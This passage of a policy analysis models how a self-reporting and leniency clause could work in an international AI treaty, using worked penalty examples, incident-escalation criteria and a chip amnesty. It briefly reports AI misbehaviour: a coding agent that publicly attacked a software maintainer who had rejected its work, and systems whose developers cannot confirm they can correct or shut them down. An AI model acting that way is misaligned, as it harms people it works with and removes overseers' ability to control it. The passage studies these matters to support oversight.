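
Suppose, with invented figures, that membership is worth 30 to a country that follows the rules, and that secret cheating would bring it another 40. The coalition penalizes half of all cheats but also a tenth of honest members. With a penalty of F, honesty is worth 30 − 0.1F on average and cheating is worth 70 − 0.5F. Honesty is the better choice if

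0.4F > 40

so the penalty must be above 100. But if staying outside is worth 0, an honest country will join only if 0.1F is less than 30, so the penalty must also be below 300.

| Cheats penalized | Honest members penalized | Penalty needed to deter cheating | Highest penalty an honest country would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 100 | 300 |
| 20% | 10% | 400 | 300 |
| 20% | 5% | 267 | 600 |

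In the second row no penalty works, because one large enough to deter cheats would also drive away honest countries. In the third row a penalty can work because the coalition makes fewer mistaken penalties, even though it catches no more cheats than in the second. Better detection would also help, as long as it didn't lead to more false accusations.

Members can also make staying outside less attractive. Under the superintelligence draft, they would generally deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries that didn't join, and could impose sanctions on them. If staying outside left a country 30 worse off in the example, it would accept a penalty of up to 600 even with the higher rate of mistakes, so a penalty between 400 and 600 would work in the second row.

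This pressure would probably work on small countries, but not on the United States or China, which would have to supply most of it. Either could leave if the penalties became too painful, and would stay mainly for fear that the other would resume racing to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and suggest starting with transparency measures and adding stricter rules later. But mild terms don't guarantee quick participation, since the Council of Europe's treaty has no penalties and only one ratification after two years.

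Leniency could make strict penalties easier for honest countries to accept. If all the mistaken penalties in the example came from violations by companies, and an honest government could halve its penalty by reporting them, the highest acceptable penalty would double from 300 to 600. The discount would fail if governments that had secretly ordered a violation could also claim it by blaming a company.

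## How could a self-reporting clause in an AI agreement work?

A treaty that reduced penalties for governments that report their own violations would have to say which governments qualify, how soon they must report and what obligations they would still have. No published draft of an AI agreement appears to set such terms. Scher and colleagues would require governments to report illegal training runs, but offer them nothing in return.

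Other papers supply some of the missing pieces, though usually for companies under national law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbor that could give companies reduced penalties or immunity if they find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. It would not cover certain serious or bad-faith cases. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for deciding which AI incidents other countries need to hear about.

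The table combines these ideas into a clause for a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. Terms marked "Inferred" are adapted from leniency programs in other fields, and nobody seems to have proposed them for an AI treaty.

| Term | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible events | Breaches of the limits on training, chips and research, plus a list of dangerous incidents | Limits from Scher and colleagues, incidents from Gomez and colleagues |
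| Deadline | A developer has 24 hours if people are in imminent danger and 15 days otherwise. Its government then has 72 hours to send a first notice and 60 days to send a full account. | Developer's deadlines from California law, government's deadlines inferred |
| Recipient | The developer tells its government, which tells the coalition's technical body | Second step from Scher and colleagues, first step inferred |
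| Reduction | No sanctions if the report comes before another country raises the matter, and half the sanctions if it comes later | Inferred |
| Stopping and repair | The government halts the activity, admits inspectors and repairs the damage | Halt from Scher and colleagues, correction from *Frontier AI Auditing*, inspectors inferred |
| Exclusions | No reduction for a breach that the government ordered, or for a repeat within three years | Bad-faith exclusion from *Frontier AI Auditing*, repeat rule inferred from EPA's policy |
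| Concealment | Double sanctions if officials knew of the breach and hid it | Ban on concealment from Scher and colleagues, doubling inferred |

### Which events a government could report

Breaches are fairly easy to list because the draft treaty defines most of them with numbers. A government could report a training run above the limit, an undeclared cluster of chips, or forbidden research. But the best-known incidents of 2026 involved models doing things nobody intended, and many of those incidents would not break any of the treaty's limits.

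Gomez and colleagues offer a way to select the incidents that matter to other countries. They ask eight questions in order, which lead to international escalation, a milder alert or no action. Three situations call for immediate escalation, even if nobody has confirmed any harm:

- A model has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model, the numbers that make it work, and the developer can't confirm that it has contained the theft.
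- A developer can't confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its own system.

World Health Organization rules similarly require countries to report even a single case of smallpox or SARS.

A developer can see that someone has copied its model, but it usually can't see what the thieves do next. If it only has to report confirmed harm, the report may come too late to help. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that most official definitions of an AI incident, including the EU's, still refer to harm that has already happened. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set a higher threshold, tying safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

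The remaining questions are how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders and whether anyone can undo it. Several small incidents can count as one if they share a cause and occur within about 30 days for a shared technical fault, or about 90 days for similar behavior in different companies' models. A near miss leads to an alert if it could have caused severe harm and other developers' systems might fail in the same way. When Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten cases, five warranted escalation and two warranted an alert. One alert concerned a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

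When an incident breaks no rule, the coalition has no penalty to waive, but the clause could bar other governments from using the report as evidence, as American aviation rules do for pilots. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests "good faith" credits for companies that disclose near misses, and governments could earn them too. A government's record of useful alerts would then count in its favor if it later had to report a breach.

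Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of their criteria because responders can rarely establish it in the first days. This makes sense for the duty to report, since other countries need a warning about stolen weights whether or not the theft was an inside job. Intent should matter later, when the coalition decides how much to reduce the penalty.

### When to report, and to whom

The table gives the developer and its government separate deadlines. If they shared one deadline, counted from when the developer discovered the breach, a company that hid an illegal training run for a year would make its government lose the discount. In its first notice, the government would need to state only what happened, where, and whether it has stopped.

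A report should earn the full waiver only if it comes before other countries have found the violation. The draft treaty's dispute process provides a convenient cutoff. A country with a concern about another notifies that country's government and the coalition's leaders. The notified government must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A report that arrives before such a notice would count as voluntary. The notice would have to name a site or an activity, because otherwise a rival could send vague complaints about everything and permanently prevent the other country from earning the full waiver.

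The clause shouldn't copy the US Justice Department's rule that a disclosure is voluntary only if nobody had a duty to make it, because the treaty itself would create that duty and no report would count as voluntary.

Choosing who receives a self-report is more difficult. Under the draft, the coalition's technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered, so each government's confession would go straight to the other. A neutral office that removed identifying details, as NASA does for pilots, would make reporting safer. But neither government would be likely to join an agreement that let an official know about the other's illegal training run and keep quiet. Confidentiality could realistically keep a report from the public, financial markets and most other countries, but not from the reporting government's main rival.

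### What a confession would cost a government

Suppose the sanction for a breach is 100, the chance of detection is 0.4, and follow-on costs such as lost trust and trade come to 50 whenever the breach becomes known. A government that stays silent faces an average cost of

0.4 × (100 + 50) = 60

If the government reports and receives a half reduction, it faces 50 in sanctions and 50 in follow-on costs, for a total of 100. With a full waiver, it faces only the 50 in follow-on costs. A half reduction is therefore too small to make reporting worthwhile, and even a 90 percent reduction would only make the government indifferent between reporting and staying silent.

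Doubling the sanction for concealment raises the expected loss from staying silent to 0.4 × (200 + 50) = 100. A government offered a half reduction would now lose the same amount by reporting as by staying silent, while one offered a full waiver would lose 50 less by reporting.

Confidential reporting reduces what a government loses by confessing. Suppose it cuts the follow-on losses after a confession from 50 to 20, while a government caught by inspectors still suffers the full 50.

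| Arrangement | Silence | Report with half reduction | Report with full waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sanction, public report | 60 | 100 | 50 |
| Doubled sanction for concealment, public report | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Ordinary sanction, confidential report | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| Doubled sanction for concealment, confidential report | 100 | 70 | 20 |

Halving the penalty works only in the last row. With both measures in place, the coalition could set a confessor's penalty at almost 80 and still get the report. It should set the penalty as high as it can while still getting the report, since a full waiver combined with secrecy would lower a violator's loss from 60 to 20 and might encourage governments to take more risks.

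The clause nevertheless offers a full waiver because the coalition can't rely on either measure. The main rival will read every report, so secrecy may reduce the government's loss by much less than 30. The coalition can also double the sanction only if it proves concealment. If it could prove concealment in only half of the cases it detected, the expected loss from silence would be 80 instead of 100, and halving the sanction for a public report would fail again.

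A half reduction is enough to make reporting worthwhile once another country has named a suspicious site. If the chance of detection rises to 0.8, the government's expected loss is 120 if it stays silent, even without the doubling, and 100 if it reports. It still does better to report before anyone asks, so it has a reason to come forward, which the International Atomic Energy Agency's treatment of Egypt failed to provide.

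### Stopping, repairing and giving back the gain

The draft treaty lists extra monitoring, surrender of AI hardware and sanctions among the possible responses to a breach. The coalition could waive the sanctions but should keep the extra monitoring, because it needs to know that the activity has stopped. Under the draft, a training run that a government has halted may resume only with the technical body's approval.

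The government should also have to delete the illegally trained model or lock it away under inspection. Otherwise it could train the model, confess and keep the result. But a government that wanted the model badly enough to break a treaty won't report itself if it has to give the model up. EPA's policy has the same problem with expensive violations. Governments will mainly use the clause when they discover a violation by someone else, such as a company or a rogue laboratory.

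Full repair is sometimes too expensive. For example, if false information has contaminated the training data of several companies' models, those companies might have to retrain them all. Gomez and colleagues borrow an idea from environmental cleanup, where regulators may accept some remaining pollution on land that will become a factory site. The coalition and the government could agree on a similar "target state" early on, so the government knows what it still has to do.

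### Governments that break the rules on purpose

A government that ordered an illegal training run would get no reduction. It could still avoid the doubling by confessing, but this wouldn't be enough to make confessing worthwhile. In the example, confessing would cost it 150, compared with 100 for staying silent.

Excluding deliberate breaches from leniency would leave out secret state projects, the violations that other countries fear most. Antitrust authorities forgive deliberate offenders because they would otherwise never hear about many cartels. But an AI treaty that forgave deliberate breaches in advance would let a government try to win the race in secret and escape punishment if the attempt failed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on a secret project and potentially billions more on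 deceiving inspectors. A lower penalty is unlikely to persuade such a government to report itself.

The clause could make one exception, for new leaders who report their predecessors' violations, as Romania's did in 1992. Inspectors might never find these violations otherwise. For a government that wants to abandon its own secret program, a private deal like Libya's would probably work better than a standing rule.

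### The two levels of reporting

A government can't report a violation it doesn't know about. Suppose a company finds that one of its teams has trained a model above the limit. If it tells its government, the government can report the breach and escape sanctions, but the company may still face prosecution at home, lawsuits from investors and a ban on buying foreign chips. Its lawyers will probably advise it to say nothing, in which case the international waiver has no effect.

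*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes the same behavior in cybersecurity. Companies and insurers that want to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and hide the findings of an investigation so that nobody can use them as evidence of negligence.

Suppose 30 percent of companies that discover a breach tell their governments, and governments pass on 90 percent of those reports. The coalition then learns of 27 percent of the breaches. Even if leniency for governments persuaded them to pass on every report, this would rise only to 30 percent. If protection at home persuaded 60 percent of companies to report, the coalition would learn of 54 percent of the breaches, with governments still passing on 90 percent of reports.

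Each member would therefore need a domestic program that matched the international one. Scher and colleagues' draft might make this difficult, because it requires every country to punish forbidden research. A government that waived the punishment for a company that confessed could be accused of breaking the treaty, so the self-reporting clause should explicitly allow such waivers.

Members would also have to promise not to use a forwarded report to prosecute, sue or sanction the company it concerns. Without that promise, the United States could blacklist a Chinese developer that had confessed to the authorities in Beijing. Companies that report themselves could get a narrower version of the draft's whistleblower protections, but they would still have to compensate people they had harmed.

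Leniency for companies can also conflict with a government's need to clear itself. Other countries will suspect that the government was behind the company's violation, and a tough prosecution would be the clearest way to show that it wasn't. But if a company is punished harshly after reporting itself, the next one would keep quiet. Inspectors could look for other evidence of whether the government was involved, such as who paid for the chips and what officials knew, and prosecutors could charge only individuals who broke the rules on purpose. Some governments would still find it easier to prosecute the company.

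A legal duty to report would help at the first level. Gomez and colleagues argue for one because developers are usually the first to see a danger and have the least reason to disclose it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests requiring reports from developers while keeping them voluntary for businesses that use the models. It adds that reporting systems may work better with safe harbors or other incentives. A law can both require reports and reward them, as long as being required to report doesn't disqualify a company from the reward.

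### Where a race to report could arise

Some AI violations involve partners who could report each other, as cartel members do. A company that diverts chips to a forbidden data center needs a buyer, and both have records of the deal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that chip producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a registry, and suggests that each advanced chip could carry a unique digital ID. If a chip then turned up in the wrong place, investigators would know whom to ask, and the seller would have good reason to report the deal before the buyer did.

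A cloud company and its client could be in a similar race. The client knows what it is training, while the host knows how many chips the client is using and how much it pays. Suppose the host earns 5 from an illegal run and has a 4 percent chance of being caught and sanctioned 100. It expects to gain 1 by staying silent. If it also thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the client will confess first, its total risk rises to almost 14 percent and it expects to lose about 9. It would do better to report, even if it had to hand back the 5.

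The host has less reason than the client to keep a violation secret, because it earns only a fee while the client gets a powerful model. An authority that wanted to start a race to report should therefore publicize its offer to cloud companies and chip dealers.

Immunity would have to go only to the first party to report across all member countries. If the host and the client were in different countries and each government gave immunity to the first party that reported to it, both could escape punishment, and neither would have much to fear from the other reporting first. The coalition could prevent this by keeping a single queue for all member countries, with a marker to hold an applicant's place.

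The race to confess disappears if one government controls all the participants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) plans for cases in which a government organizes its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to collude. A host in such a country has no reason to fear that its client will confess, and may have much more to fear from its own government if it confesses itself.

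There is also no race to report first when an incident happens inside a single company, or when two rival governments cheat separately, because neither government has inside evidence against the other. In these cases, only employees might report first. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs could provide some assurance with little preparation, whereas technical checks still need a lot of development.

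### An opening amnesty for undeclared chips

When an agreement takes effect, many chips will already be in places that no inspector knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of the total. Most owners of the remaining chips are probably not hiding anything, but Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China alone.

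Koopmanschap and Barten expect owners to declare most existing chips when the agreement begins. An amnesty could persuade them to include some of the smaller clusters that satellites would miss.

The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100s, but under its timetable, authorities would spend two years finding clusters of between 16 and 100 chips. An owner who misses the first deadline has a reason to keep hiding a cluster for the rest of that time. An amnesty could cancel all penalties for chips declared within the 120 days, then reduce them by a shrinking amount until the end of the second year. For this to work, the penalties would have to be severe enough that owners want to avoid them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments when officials find chips in unauthorized hands.

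An owner's decision to declare secret chips would also depend on what happens to the chips afterward. Suppose someone secretly owns 64 H100s worth $2 million and sees a 10 percent chance of losing them and paying a $5 million fine, so hiding them costs $700,000 on average. If the owner can move them to a monitored data center for $100,000 and keep using them remotely, declaring them is the better choice. If the government confiscates declared chips without paying for them, the owner will hide them.

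Scher and colleagues propose terms that would suit such an owner. Governments could buy the chips, or let owners keep them in monitored buildings with subsidized electricity. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price and destroy them, so that nobody repairs them in secret.

Chinese owners of smuggled chips might also hide them to protect their suppliers, even if China had promised not to punish the owners. The draft asks for serial numbers where available, and American prosecutors could use these to trace a chip to whoever exported it illegally. The United States could agree not to use the register in export cases, but it would then be forgiving smugglers in return for learning where the chips went. Many American officials would dislike that bargain, though locating the chips is probably worth more to the coalition than convicting the smugglers.

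When governments repeat tax amnesties, people learn to wait for the next one, but an amnesty for chips is more likely to be the last. If the coalition tracks every new chip from the factory, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the hidden stock can't grow after a country joins. Governments could still stockpile chips while they negotiate, so the amnesty should cover only chips acquired before the talks became public.

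The amnesty should also end after 120 days for government-owned chips. Otherwise, a government with a secret reserve could declare most of its chips, hide the rest, and call them an oversight if inspectors found them.

### Could governments report safely?

A report may reveal secrets. If researchers found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model, a rival could learn how to do it from a full account of the breach. The draft treaty lets officials examine training code and data at the site but forbids inspectors from removing storage devices. Reports could similarly keep the technical details on site, with the first notice giving only the type, size and date of the breach. This would protect a large data set better than an idea, because an inspector can remember an idea.

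Governments may also doubt that their rivals will keep the promise. In the worked example, a government loses 50 if it reports and receives a full waiver, and 60 if it stays silent. If rivals might impose the sanction of 100 anyway, reporting is worthwhile only if the chance that they do so is below 10 percent. Doubling the sanction for concealment raises that limit to 50 percent, so a heavier penalty for silence can make reporting worthwhile even when governments have considerable distrust of their rivals.

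A country that confesses may face worse than sanctions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers agreements verified with special chips, predicts that countries would retaliate against a member that failed to comply, probably by ceasing to comply themselves. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a confession could give other members grounds to sabotage the confessing country's data centers or, as a last resort, attack them.

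The draft also says that protective action must end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped. A self-reporting clause could apply this limit earlier, barring members from protective action while the reporting government keeps the machines off and gives inspectors full access. A frightened rival might ignore the rule, but it would have less reason to be frightened if its own inspectors were in the data center.

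Someone also has to decide whether a report meets the conditions. If the United States and China must both agree to grant or withdraw the waiver, each can deny it to the other and block the withdrawal of its own after a false report. The technical body's director-general would be a better judge, although the draft lets the Executive Council recall that official. Adding members to the council would also help.

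### Would governments report anything serious?

Governments might report mostly minor violations, as companies have done under the EPA's policy, and keep quiet about a hidden data center. *Deviant Machines* (2026) finds that nearly all the AI incidents it examined appear to fall outside California's reporting law, so the public depends largely on what developers choose to publish. Developers can also overlook incidents, as Anthropic did when its first search of its records missed one of four.

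Several terms in the clause would make trivial reports less useful to a government. The government would earn a waiver only for the breach it reported, so a report about one cluster would not cover another. The coalition would not reduce inspections in return for reports, which would prevent the "enforcement holiday" that Stafford worried about. Gomez and colleagues' rule for combining related incidents would also let officials learn from small failures that the government expected them to ignore.

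Officials could also compare a country's reports with independent tests. *Deviant Machines* singles out the UK AI Security Institute's report on its own tests because a government agency wrote it and it includes the number of test runs. If such tests found that a model took a dangerous action in one of every thousand runs, officials would have reason to ask a country that used the same model millions of times why it had reported nothing. This method can't reveal a hidden data center, so the coalition would still depend on inspectors, spies and whistleblowers to find one.

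### Breaches that nobody can undo

Some breaches do permanent harm. Once thieves have copied a dangerous model, for example, its developer can't get the copy back. It may seem wrong to forgive a government for such an accident, especially if its carelessness made the theft possible.

To judge whether harm is permanent, Gomez and colleagues ask whether anyone can stop it, whether the developer can regain control, whether engineers can restore the systems, and whether society can recover. Responders can often answer the first question within hours, but the last may take years. Since nobody knows the full damage at the start, Gomez and colleagues recommend acting on the worst plausible estimate and revising it later.

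A report is most valuable while someone can still stop the harm or regain control. Even after that, other countries can use it to warn likely targets and strengthen their defenses. If the clause excluded all irreversible harm, governments would have the least reason to report the incidents others most needed to know about. The coalition could instead suspend sanctions as soon as it received the report, and make the waiver final only when it understood the damage. The reporting government would still owe compensation. A government whose negligence led to a disaster might reasonably lose part of the waiver, but negotiators would have to write that rule into the treaty in advance, and even then some governments would stay silent.

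No such compromise is available for the outcome that Scher and colleagues fear most, a superintelligence that could kill everyone, because a confession would be useless once someone had built it. Leniency could help only earlier, if a government learned of a hidden cluster or a first illegal training run while there was still time to switch off the machines.
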